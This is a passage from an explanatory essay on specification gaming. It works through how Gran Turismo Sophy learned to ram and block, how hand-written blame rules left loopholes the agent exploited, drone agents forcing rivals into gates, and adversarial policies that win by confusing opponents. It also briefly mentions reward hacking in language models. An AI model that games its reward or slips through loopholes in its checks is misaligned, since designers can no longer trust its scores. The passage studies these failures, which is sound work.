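Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based. This is a good diagnosis, but potential-based shaping would not teach the boat to race. A lap and a back-and-forth move both return the boat to where it started, so a potential based on its position would give no net reward for either. A simple repair is to deduct 3 points whenever the boat backs off an arrow. Going back and forth then loses 2 points every two moves, while a lap still gains 4. This change is easy to make because the designers know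 they want clockwise progress and can measure it on every move.

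## Why did a Gran Turismo agent learn to ram and block?

Fair driving is much harder to measure than clockwise progress on a grid. Sony AI wanted its racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to win and to drive fairly in the realistic PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Shortly before its first match against top human players, in July 2021, the agent was ramming opponents and blocking them. Its reward depended partly on the gap between its car and those nearby, so it could gain by slowing them down. It had found ways to do this that its collision penalties didn't cover.

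### The test before the match

Just over a week before the match, the team ran a private test against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. According to Sony AI's September 2022 account, the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked far too aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The testers told the team that such agents would be thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship.

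The developers reported this behaviour themselves and published clips of it, and they had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. They gave no count of the collisions, so nobody outside the company can say how often the agents rammed opponents. Unlike the boat's crashes in CoastRunners, these collisions moved opponents out of the way, and Sophy could gain reward from that.

### Why progress alone taught the agent to follow

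Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe each term of the agent's reward in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. Ten times a second, the agent received its own position and speed and those of nearby cars, and chose how much to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its main reward was the number of metres it had advanced along the centre line of the track since the previous step. It lost points for leaving the track, hitting a wall or skidding. On an empty track, the agent was faster than 95 percent of the human players in a reference set within a day or two, and it eventually beat the best human lap times on all three tracks the team used.

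With other cars on the track, the agent learned from the same reward to follow the car in front. If that car was fast enough, the agent could stay behind it and collect plenty of reward without risking a crash.

In an invented example, the agent follows a rival at 50 metres a second and could go half a metre a second faster with a clear road. Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. With that discount, the extra speed adds about 5 points over the whole future, while a crash that stops the car for five seconds loses about 200. Trying to pass therefore lowers the agent's expected reward if it leads to such a crash more than about once in 40 attempts.

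The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on opponents. For each opponent nearby, the agent received

gap before the step − gap after the step,

where the gap is the distance along the track from the agent to the opponent, and is negative when the opponent is behind. An agent that goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead earns 20 points, before the designers multiply the total by a weight. The reward is symmetric, so the agent loses the same amount if the rival gets back in front. Wurman and colleagues wanted this symmetry for two reasons. It prevents the agent from earning points by repeatedly dropping back and catching up, which was the flaw in the bicycle's reward, and it encourages the agent to defend its position.

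The passing reward raised the agent's scores substantially. In simulated races between two teams of four, with 39 points split between them, Wurman and colleagues found that an agent trained without the reward averaged about 14.9 points, compared with 19.7 for the standard version.

### Why slowing an opponent pays

The gap shrinks when the agent moves forward and grows when the opponent does, so the passing reward for one opponent can also be written as

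metres the agent advances − metres the opponent advances.

The agent therefore gets the same passing reward for each metre the opponent loses as for each metre it gains itself. It also gets the progress reward for the metres it gains, so going faster still brings more reward per metre. But a car already close to the limit of its tyres can rarely gain another 10 metres in a corner, whereas a well-placed bump can set a rival back 10 metres almost at once.

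Suppose progress has a weight of 1 and passing a weight of 2. The agent bumps a rival, who loses 15 metres, and loses 3 metres itself. It earns 24 points for gaining 12 metres on the rival and loses 3 points of progress, for a net gain of 21 points before any collision penalty. A penalty of 10 points would still leave the agent better off for bumping, but a penalty of 25 would not. In general, contact raises the agent's reward when the passing weight times the metres gained on the opponent exceeds the collision penalty plus the points lost in progress.

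Blocking can increase the agent's reward even without contact. Suppose a rival close behind is 2 metres a second faster. If the agent lets it through, it loses 4 points a second in passing reward. If the agent moves across the track to hold the rival up and slows itself by half a metre a second, it loses only half a point a second. With the progress reward alone, the agent would still lose that half a point by blocking, so it would have no reason to block. Ramming is less clear-cut, because an agent rewarded only for progress might still gain by knocking a slow car out of its path.

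The passing reward covers only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, which limits what the agent can gain by ruining an opponent's race. Delaying a rival who is already more than 20 metres behind adds no reward, so one opponent can yield at most about 60 metres' worth of reward in a single pass. The agent also has no incentive to block a car 30 metres back. But the rewards for all nearby opponents are added together, so holding up three cars in a queue gives three times as much reward as holding up one.

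The passing reward closely resembles potential-based shaping, except that the designers did not multiply the new gap by the discount factor. If they had, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the term could not have changed which policy was best, and following a fast car might have remained the best policy. Without that factor, the agent benefits from gaining ground early, even if it later loses it. If it gains 30 metres on a rival and the rival recovers them ten seconds later, the agent is still about 19 points ahead after discounting (before weighting). This may be why, as Wurman and colleagues observed, Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight even when that left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also means that a bump can increase the agent's discounted reward even when its effect is only temporary.

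These calculations show that the reward could favour ramming and blocking, but not how much of Sophy's aggression came from the passing reward. Measuring that would require training agents with and without the passing reward and counting their collisions. Sony has reported the passing reward's effect on team scores but not on collisions.

### What a collision costs in practice

The reward weights of a later Sony agent give a better idea of the penalties used in practice. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained an agent to drive in Gran Turismo 7 from camera images, using a racing reward taken from Wurman and colleagues. Progress has a weight of 1 and overtaking a weight of 3. The penalty for contact with another car is a fixed 6 points, plus half the square of the difference in speed between the two cars.

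A gentle touch that lasts one step therefore loses the agent about as many points as falling back 2 metres against a nearby opponent. If speeds are in metres per second, a touch at a speed difference of 5 metres a second loses it 18.5 points, equal to a little over 6 metres. The invented bump above, which gained 12 metres on the rival for a loss of 3, would earn 33 points with these weights, so the agent would still gain points after either penalty.

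So the penalty makes most collisions unprofitable, but not all of them. Most don't pay off because the agent may spin, the cars may stay in contact for several steps, or the rival may lose very little. An agent that learned to nudge other cars reliably would have more to gain from contact.

### Penalising every collision

Sony's engineers tried several designs before reaching a combination like this one. The first and simplest penalized the agent for any collision it was involved in. In early tests against Polyphony's players, agents trained this way were sometimes too timid. One braked while an opponent was passing it, and another braked too cautiously while following.

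Sony AI attributes this partly to the penalties the agent received for collisions that other drivers caused. If the agent cannot control whether someone else hits it, it can reduce its expected penalty only by staying away from other cars. Suppose racing side by side through a corner carries a 5 percent chance of contact. With a penalty of 20 points, the agent loses 1 point on average, and fighting for the corner is probably worthwhile. With a penalty of 2,000, it loses 100 points on average and does better to give way.

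To demonstrate the effect, the engineers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round the track alone. This is also specification gaming, though a harmless kind, because the agent avoided collisions by not racing. A less extreme version of this behavior would have been a serious weakness in a match, because human players could have learned to bully the agent out of the way.

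### Assigning blame

The engineers then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which driver was at fault in a collision, but they didn't have enough labelled examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the few examples they had and on conversations with stewards, the human referees for these races.

Every version of the rules failed because the agent found loopholes that let it hit opponents without being penalized. Sony AI identifies this as the problem in the test before the July match. Wurman and colleagues report that the policies became much too aggressive as the team tried to model blame more accurately.

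More accurate rules probably led to worse driving because the agent's collisions differed from those in the human races the rules were based on. Suppose a rule matches the stewards' decisions on 95 out of 100 recorded collisions. The drivers in those collisions were not trying to exploit the rule. The agent, however, tries an enormous number of manoeuvres, and training strengthens any that gain ground without a penalty, so more and more of its collisions will be of the kinds the rule gets wrong. A blanket penalty is much less accurate about blame, but the agent can't escape it by changing how the contact happens.

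### A small penalty for everything and larger ones for clear faults

In the last week before the match, the team combined the two approaches. It restored the penalty for any contact but kept it small, and added larger penalties for contact that was more clearly the agent's fault.

The rear-end penalty applied when the agent hit a car in front of it, and grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a difference of 10 metres a second brought four times the penalty of a difference of 5. A further penalty, for "unsporting" collisions, applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the 24 Hours of Le Mans. It covered rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and any collision in a curve unless an opponent had caused it by hitting the agent from behind. Wurman and colleagues had found that raising the general penalty on this track made the agent very timid.

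The definitions of the penalties determine what the agent pays in different situations:

| What the agent does | Any-collision penalty | Rear-end penalty | Unsporting penalty (Sarthe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into the car ahead on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sideswipes a car slightly behind it on a straight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brakes suddenly, so that the car behind hits it | Yes | No | No |
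| Swerves in front of a faster car, which brakes in time | No | No | No |

The third row shows why the small general penalty matters. A driver who brakes sharply in front of a rival may well be at fault, but neither of the more selective penalties applies, because the rival runs into the back of the driver's car. With only those two penalties, the agent could have gained ground this way without being penalized. This is only an example of what a loophole could look like, since Sony AI hasn't described the ones its agents found.

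The last row is a limitation of the whole scheme. Every penalty requires contact, so the agent is not penalized for blocking a driver who avoids contact. Wurman and colleagues observed blocking among the finished agent's skills, and whether it is a foul depends on how the agent does it.

Restoring the general penalty did not bring back the timid driving. Sony AI says this is because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had practised against more suitable opponents.

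Part of the improvement came from the information the agent received. An early version sent out virtual rays that measured the distance to other cars but not their speed. The rays also had blind spots, since a car could sit between two of them or behind another car. A later version divided the area around the agent into a grid, which could show only one car per cell. The final version listed the cars ahead and behind in order, with their positions, speeds and accelerations. An agent that can tell when the car in front is slowing down is less likely to hit it by accident, so the same collision penalty gives it less reason to back off when it is close to another car.

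### What happened when the team removed the penalties

To test the final penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others without any collision penalties. Four copies of each altered agent raced four copies of the agent that had competed in October, in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged all the altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

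This is good evidence that the penalties were suppressing behaviour that the rest of the reward did not discourage, but weaker evidence that the agents rammed opponents to gain an advantage. Without a collision penalty, an agent may hit others because doing so increases its reward or because it has no reason to take care, as with the boat in CoastRunners, and a count of collisions includes both cases.

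The choice of training opponents also affected the results. The team trained five agents against each of three groups: the game's built-in drivers, earlier agents prone to causing accidents, and a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents. Agents trained against the mixture scored the most team points and were best at avoiding questionable collisions.

Agents trained only against built-in drivers caused many collisions and scored only moderately. Wurman and colleagues describe them as too aggressive, while Sony AI's account puts more weight on their lack of experience with varied opponents, which would make them clumsy rather than aggressive. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. An engineer could not have predicted either result from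 the reward function alone.

Training the agent against copies of itself was also not enough. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has never encountered this will hit the back of the car and receive the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that this does not happen in Go or chess, where players are not penalized for an opponent's poor move.

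### Why stewards' judgements were hard to turn into numbers

Racing rules describe many situations in which a driver may deserve a penalty, but they are ambiguous, and some accidental contact is acceptable. Stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. They can watch a replay to judge whether a driver left enough room or braked unexpectedly early.

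Sophy's reward was much more limited. The game's data showed whether two cars had touched but not who was to blame. The reward function compared two moments a tenth of a second apart, but fault often depends on something that happened well before the contact. Two collisions with the same positions and speeds at impact can deserve different verdicts if, in one of them, the driver ahead had just moved across without warning.

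A larger collection of judged incidents would have helped, but perhaps not completely, because people disagree about good racing. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 to compare pairs of agents and choose the one that better combined winning with obeying the rules and good sportsmanship. The participants agreed about 79 percent of the time. They judged whole drives and weren't trained stewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often stewards agree about a particular collision. But a program trained on such judgements would have to learn from examples that contradict one another.

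Sony also could not rely on the game's own penalties. A penalized driver has to slow to 100 kilometres an hour in certain zones of the track, and so loses time and places. With Sophy's discount factor, a loss one minute in the future counts for about 0.2 percent as much as an immediate one, so the agent would hardly have taken stewards' penalties into account even if stewards had watched every training race. The designers needed a penalty that applied at the moment of contact, when there was the least evidence about who was to blame.

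### The matches in July and October

In each event, four Sophy cars raced four of the best Japanese players on three tracks, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won 86 points to 70 in July, and Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

According to Sony AI, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning in July, while the humans received one infraction. That is respectable for agents that had faced likely disqualification little more than a week earlier. *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, a 2022 article in MIT Technology Review, quotes one of the human drivers, Takuma Miyazono, who recalled that Sophy pushed the humans off the track several times by going into corners aggressively, and that they had to hold back in the turns to avoid this. If so, the July count understates how aggressive the agents were, because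 by giving way the humans prevented collisions that stewards would have punished.

Miyazono found the October agent very different. It left just enough room for a car beside it in a corner, and racing it felt like racing another person. According to the article, penalties were a key cause of the July defeat, and better etiquette was the main reason for the October win.

The penalty counts do not support such a strong conclusion. In October, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings there. So it did not collect fewer contact penalties than in July, yet it won easily. The team had also enlarged the neural network, improved the training and changed the opponents. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) instead attributes the July loss to weak tactics among several cars at high speed in the final race.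 Better etiquette may well have helped, and Miyazono's testimony is good evidence that the driving had changed, but three races per event are too few to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The team chose the October agents from thousands of policies saved during its experiments. It filtered the policies by lap time, collisions and time off the track. A committee then studied the figures and videos, ran tournaments between the best candidates and had test drivers race against them. For Sarthe, where eight cars reach the first tight corners almost together, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres because it handled the start well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the leading Sophy car collided with a human driver's car in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered and won.

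The October agents therefore behaved well partly because of the reward and partly because people rejected agents that behaved badly. Wurman and colleagues do not report how the stewards would have judged a randomly chosen agent trained with the final reward. The training comparisons come closer to testing this, because they used each agent as it was at the end of training. The standard version behaved relatively well in them.

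### What Sony has published since

Sony added Sophy to Gran Turismo 7 as a limited release in February 2023 and permanently that November. Sony AI writes that later versions show more sportsmanship, but it gives no collision figures for them. The research papers provide more evidence, though most of their tests use the game's built-in drivers as opponents instead of people.

The baseline Sophy that Ma and colleagues describe still has a reward for gaining on nearby opponents and a penalty for any contact. It also has a complicated penalty for contact judged to be the agent's fault, based on the square of the difference in velocity. So after 2021 Sony kept a blame rule but combined it with a penalty that applies whoever is at fault.

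For the camera-driven agent of Lee and colleagues, the balance still depends on the circumstances. In each test race, the agent started last and drove four laps against 19 built-in drivers. On a narrow Tokyo track it won by a larger margin than either Sophy or a human world champion did, perhaps because it could see which way other cars were pointing, whereas Sophy treats each opponent as a single point. At Sarthe it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. Lee and colleagues think this was mostly chance at the crowded first corner. They also think Sophy had less contact there because it had precise information about where the other cars were, so the camera agent may have caused some of its contact by misjudging their positions.

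Ma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the reward function. They told GPT-4o to design rewards for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round the system trained several agents, a second model chose the best one using video and driving data, and a person gave feedback on it. The team repeated the whole procedure ten times. To check sportsmanship, they measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it was off the track. They added the second measure because some agents had gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. An agent passed if it did no worse than the worst of five Sophy agents.

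All ten final agents passed, and three of them finished higher on average than Sophy. When the team replaced the human feedback with a language model's, only three of ten passed. The models chose roughly the right things to reward, since all 200 reward functions included something to discourage collisions, but without a person's comments on the driving they often weighted them badly.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the team adjusted the weights of a poorly performing reward function until its rewards were almost perfectly correlated with those of the best one over a varied set of recorded drives. In one case, the retrained agent finished higher than before but collided more. Two reward functions can give nearly the same rewards on recorded drives and still produce different driving, because an agent explores situations during training that the recordings do not contain.

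Time in contact is itself only a proxy for sportsmanship. It counts a collision the same way no matter who caused it, and it leaves out blocking that makes the driver behind brake to avoid contact.

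## When is obstructing an opponent cheating, and when is it good play?

Sony treated ramming and blocking as faults that its engineers had to train out of the agent. Researchers who race small drones have reported very similar behaviour as an achievement. Whether obstruction counts as a success or a failure depends mostly on what the designers wanted and how they scored the agents.

### The drone that forced its rival into a gate

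Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of 32-gram quadcopters in simulation to race each other through a course of square gates, then flew them in a real hall with no further training. Most earlier racing drones earned reward for every bit of progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues wanted to know whether fast flying and tactics would appear if they rewarded little except being ahead.

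A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race, 0.1 for lesser contact, and a small amount for turning sharply. The reward had no term for blocking or overtaking.

In simulated races against three other kinds of agent, the competitive drones won about 91 percent of races on average. Without obstacles, they beat agents trained alone and rewarded for progress in all 50 races on a figure-of-eight track and in 42 of 50 on a more complex one. With obstacles, the progress-trained agents never completed a three-lap run, because their reward discouraged moving away from the next gate to get around an obstacle.

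In one real race, a drone with a very small lead took a wide line into a gate, forcing the drone behind to the outside, where it hit the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as a learned blocking manoeuvre and as evidence of rich strategy. For comparison, they show the safer path a drone flew when its opponent had already crashed. They describe only one such block and do not report how often the drones did this.

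The manoeuvre resembles the aggressive cornering that Takuma Miyazono complained about in Gran Turismo. Sony considered that cornering a defect because it wanted an agent that people would enjoy racing. Pasumarti and colleagues wanted to see whether tactics would emerge from a reward for winning, and the opponent in the gate frame was another drone, not a person.

### What a rival's crash is worth

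We can use the published reward values to estimate how much a drone gains when its rival crashes. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for turning, a drone that leads for a whole lap of the complex track earns 60 points for the six gates and 50 for the lap, or 110 in total. A drone that trails for the whole lap earns 30. If two drones are equally likely to lead, each earns 70 points a lap on average. If one crashes out, the other can expect 110 as long as it keeps flying, a gain of 40 points a lap.

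The 2-point crash penalty is tiny by comparison. A drone has a much better reason not to ram its opponent: a crash may also end its own race, and it would lose all the points it would have earned later. Suppose one lap remains, and ramming knocks out either only the rival or both drones. In an even race, a drone gains on average by ramming if this knocks out only the rival more than about 64 percent of the time. If the drone is certain to spend the lap behind, it has only 30 points to lose, and the threshold falls to about 29 percent.

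Blocking at the gate was much safer for the blocker than ramming, because the rival hit the frame instead of the blocker. The blocker also received no penalty. Sony's final penalties for Sophy all required contact between cars, so they would not have applied to a block like this either.

The drones seem to fly faster when they have more to gain from it. On the complex track, an agent averaged 5.9 metres a second while its opponent was still racing, but 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. By then it would collect the leader's points anyway, so it had less reason to take risks.

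### Racing cars that evolved

Researchers enjoyed seeing agents obstruct opponents long before these drones. In the blog post *evolutionary car racing videos*, Togelius (2006) describes simulated cars controlled by small neural networks. He and Simon Lucas started with random networks, made slightly altered copies of the ones that drove furthest in a set time, and repeated the process. He found it fascinating that no human had told the cars how to drive, or how to manoeuvre aggressively so that competitors crashed into walls. Sony's testers later objected to very similar behaviour.

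In *Arms races and car races*, Togelius and Lucas (2006) evolved controllers for two cars on the same track, using a fitness score to decide which controllers reproduced. They tried mixtures of absolute fitness, which measures how well a car does by itself, and relative fitness, which measures how well it does compared with its opponent. They found that the cars' behaviour differed systematically with the mixture.

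Suppose a car's fitness is the distance it drives minus *w* times the distance its opponent drives, where *w* runs from 0 (absolute) to 1 (relative). A shove that shortens the car's own drive by 3 metres and its opponent's by 15 raises the car's fitness whenever *w* is greater than 0.2. So if such shoves are possible, cars could evolve to use them even when their fitness is mostly absolute.

The blog post mentions only distance driven and does not say which fitness measure produced the cars that made others crash. A purely absolute measure could also have produced them, if they gained distance by pushing slower cars aside.

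### A league of opponents

More recently, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) wanted drones that could race close together without hitting each other. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained their agent in a *league*, a varied collection of opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the agent, mostly recent ones. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone to fly as fast as possible and ignored other drones. The other 16 were snapshots of four agents that had learned together.

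The variety matters because agents that always train together can come to depend on each other's habits. The four agents that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, because each had settled on its own line through the course. When copies of one of these agents raced each other, they completed only about 60 percent of the race on average.

The reward gave each drone a point for every metre of progress towards the next gate and a small rank-based bonus at every step. In a four-drone race, the leader's bonus was 0.01 and the last drone's was 0.0025. At 50 steps a second, a drone earned about 0.4 points a second more by leading than by coming last, while it earned about 15 points a second by flying at racing speed. A drone also lost points for coming within 20 centimetres of another. If it nearly touched another drone at 20 metres a second, it lost about 1.2 points in one step,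 more than it would gain by leading instead of coming last for three seconds.

A drone therefore gained little by holding up a rival, and flying too close to do it was a serious risk. Geles and colleagues still list blocking among the behaviours that emerged, along with giving way when overtaking is unsafe. They see both as signs that the agents had learned to anticipate their opponents.

Geles and colleagues compared five training methods by running 64,000 simulated races between four drones. They drew 1,000 line-ups from 20 policies, four per method, and raced each line-up 64 times from different starting positions. Policies trained alone took the most first places but crashed in most of their races. League-trained policies completed more of their races than any others and rarely came last. They were also almost as fast as the policies trained alone, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared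 with 4.93.

In a separate test, each policy raced copies of itself, with up to eight drones per race. The crash rate averaged 78 percent for policies trained alone and 23 percent for league-trained ones. This test especially penalizes policies that ignore opponents, because identical copies take the same line. Four such copies had an 85 percent chance of colliding at the first gate.

### Racing against a champion

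Geles and colleagues also raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. When each flew alone, Schaepper and the league-trained policy completed every trial. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53 percent of the distance on average before crashing or finishing. In four races against three drones at once, he completed 58 percent on average and the drones completed 92 percent.

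There were few races, and a motion-capture system gave the drones every competitor's position, whereas Schaepper saw only the view from his own drone's camera. His record is therefore weak evidence of how well he would avoid collisions if he had the same information.

Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure made the human take more risks, while their policies kept a steady safety margin. Schaepper agreed that falling behind early often forces pilots to take riskier lines. But taking those risks may have been sensible, because a pilot who cares mainly about winning loses little by crashing out of a race he is already losing, just as the trailing drone loses little by ramming. Completion rate is a good measure of safety, but a racing pilot isn't necessarily trying to maximise it.

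### How the scoring rule chooses the best policy

Which policy is best in the simulated races depends on how many points each result is worth. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only first place counts, the higher win rate of policies trained alone may outweigh their crashes. They say that league training is better under any scoring that rewards consistent finishing.

For example, suppose a bold policy wins 40 percent of its races and crashes in the other 60 percent. Suppose a careful policy comes first in 30 percent, second in 30 percent and third in 25 percent, and crashes in 15 percent. The table gives their average points per race.

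| Scoring rule | Bold policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for first, nothing else | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10, 2 and 1 for the first three places | 4.0 | 3.85 |
| 10, 6 and 4 for the first three places | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 10, 2 and 1, minus 5 for a crash | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The second row shows that rewarding second and third place may not be enough, because those rewards are too small to make up for the careful policy's fewer wins. A designer who wants safe racing has to raise the reward for finishing or the penalty for crashing until the careful policy scores higher.

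None of these rules penalizes a drone for taking a rival out of the race. A policy that crashes into others loses its own chance of points, but its score does not reflect the rival's loss. If the designers choose a policy by its final rank, the policy even benefits from any crash that removes a rival and leaves its own drone flying.

Designers make the same kind of choice when they set the reward for training. Geles and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty on flying close to opponents and found that smaller weights made flight faster but riskier. They chose a weight with which four copies of the agent still completed over 89 percent of the race. A team that cared only about first place could reasonably have chosen a smaller weight.

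### Winning without standing up

An agent can also hinder an opponent without getting in its way. In real races on the figure-of-eight track, Pasumarti and colleagues' competitive drone drew all three of its races against an agent that consistently lost to the others. The competitive drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once when both drones rushed into the first gate. Pasumarti and colleagues think the weaker drone behaved unlike anything theirs had met in training. The weaker drone behaved this way because it had transferred badly from simulation, not because it had learned a tactic.

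But an agent can learn to cause such failures. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained agents to beat particular opponents in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. The runner and its usual opponent had learned by self-play over at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker got a positive reward for winning and a negative one otherwise.

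The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, without the blocker touching it. The blocker won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the runner's usual opponent. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a similar case in a penalty shoot-out, where the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, while the striker does an odd sideways dance and falls over.

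To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, which instead always saw its opponent in a typical starting position. The runner then beat the fallen blocker 99 percent of the time. Against its usual opponent, it did worse than when it could see the real position, losing 78 percent of games. So the fallen blocker had won because of what the runner saw, and was almost useless as a physical obstacle.

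In the same game, a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1 percent of the time, so seeing unfamiliar behavior was not enough by itself to make the runner lose. The trained blocker had learned particular positions that made the runner's policy fail.

Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against a mix of the fallen blocker and the runner's usual opponent. The fallen blocker's win rate dropped to around 10 percent, though the usual opponent's rose from 48 to 57 percent. They then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the fallen blocker originally had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training had protected the runner against confusion but not against this more ordinary kind of obstruction.

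In a sumo game, even the winner depended on a rule the researchers chose. The game's creators had called it a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues wanted to allow attacks without physical contact, so they changed the rule to make the player left standing the winner. Their agent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 percent of its games against one of its three opponents, that opponent fell over while trying to tackle it. Under the old rule, any of these falls that came before contact would have been a tie.

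Gleave and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in policies that seemed strong, so these agents did what the researchers wanted. The researchers also write that the agents won by exploiting the victim's weaknesses rather than by performing the intended task, such as blocking a goal. A team that needed a goalkeeper would therefore call the same agent a clear case of specification gaming.

### Does the agent break a written rule?

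A referee would probably start by asking whether the agent broke a rule. This test is easy to apply and is the same for every player. Under it, however, the goalkeeper that wins by lying down is not cheating, because no rule of the shoot-out requires it to stand. Whether the kneeling wrestler is cheating depends on which version of the rules is in force.

Cheating is harder to identify when the only written rules are in the reward function, because an agent that games its specification scores well under those rules. Sony could recognise Sophy's ramming as a foul because motor racing has rules and stewards separate from the reward. The drones of Pasumarti and colleagues had no comparable code of conduct, so nobody could call the wide line into the gate a foul.

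Rules can also be too strict. When Sony heavily penalized its agent for every collision, the agent learned to wait at the side of the road.

### Would the designers object if they saw it?

This second test is closer to the definition of gaming because it compares the behaviour with what the designers intended. It explains why Sony and the drone researchers could reach opposite verdicts on similar manoeuvres. It also allows for unexpected solutions, which a rulebook may not. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 at the desirable end of their spectrum, though no one had asked for that move.

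The test fails when designers can't tell what they are looking at, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. A recording of a drone that ignores its opponents could mislead them less obviously. If the drone wins the recorded race, they see fast, clean flying and nothing to object to. They would find the problem only by looking at its results over many races, most of which end in a crash. Designers therefore need to see how often an agent does something and what happens to the other players, as well as a few examples.

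Whether obstruction is cheating also depends on whose objections count. The runner's trainers would presumably object to a blocker that makes it collapse, but the blocker's trainers were pleased. Competing teams will each tend to see their own agent's tricks as fair tactics.

### Does the gain come from harm instead of skill?

The third test seems to match what people dislike about ramming, since a driver who hits a rival gains without driving any better. But under this test an ordinary blocker in the running game would be cheating, even though its whole task is to make the runner fail. The boat in CoastRunners would not be cheating, because it gamed its score without gaining from harm to anyone.

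Harm and skill are also hard to separate. The drone that forced its rival into the gate frame had to judge its line at high speed, so the manoeuvre took skill and did harm. Calling it only skilful or only harmful would mean deciding in advance whether it was fair.

An experiment like the one with the hidden blocker might help separate cheating from good play, because it shows whether an agent can do the task without exploiting what its opponent sees. But a footballer's feint would also fail against a defender who couldn't see it, and most people consider feinting a skill. The fallen blocker differs from a good feint mainly in that it works against fewer opponents. It beat the runner it had trained against, but it could hardly stop a runner that did not react to it.

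The second of the three tests is the most useful, provided that the designers look at the whole record and decide beforehand whether harm to opponents matters to them. Sony had to care about such harm because the opponents were people playing its game. Pasumarti and colleagues could treat a drone in a gate frame as evidence of strategy because the drone was part of their own experiment. If they entered the same agent in a race against human pilots, they might well want to train the manoeuvre out of it.

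## What does the catalogue of cases contain, and how far can it be trusted?

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming cases in 2018, and the boat in CoastRunners is one of its best-known entries. The list has about 70 cases from work on virtual creatures, robot arms, electronic circuits and old video games. Many have a first-hand account, so there is little doubt that gaming happens in very different kinds of system. However, fewer than half of the cases involve reinforcement learning, and nobody has counted the experiments in which no gaming occurred.

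### How Krakovna put the list together

The list had 30 entries when Krakovna posted it in April 2018. She drew on existing collections by the writer Gwern Branwen, the AI researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and others, and put the cases into a common format. She also added a form for anyone to submit cases, and checked whether each submission was specification gaming or just surprising behavior.

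A large share of the cases comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Digital evolution is the method Togelius and Lucas used to produce their racing cars. Researchers in the field had told each other stories about it for decades but had rarely published them. Lehman and colleagues asked for these stories on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, with the people behind each one as co-authors.

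*Specification Gaming Examples*, an April 2024 copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, has 62 entries. Fourteen come from this paper or reached her through it, and another ten credit Branwen. A longer copy, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation* (a different problem), has 69 entries, the latest from 2023. Six of the nine cases that appear only in the longer copy concern language models. Krakovna's own spreadsheet may have grown since these copies were made.

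The list also reached game developers and journalists, who shared it on Twitter in 2018, according to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) still begins with three of the list's older cases before turning to language models.

### Points an agent can collect again and again

In the video game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. For *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an *evolution strategy*. They made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, played one game with each, averaged the best 50 into a new network, and repeated this for hours.

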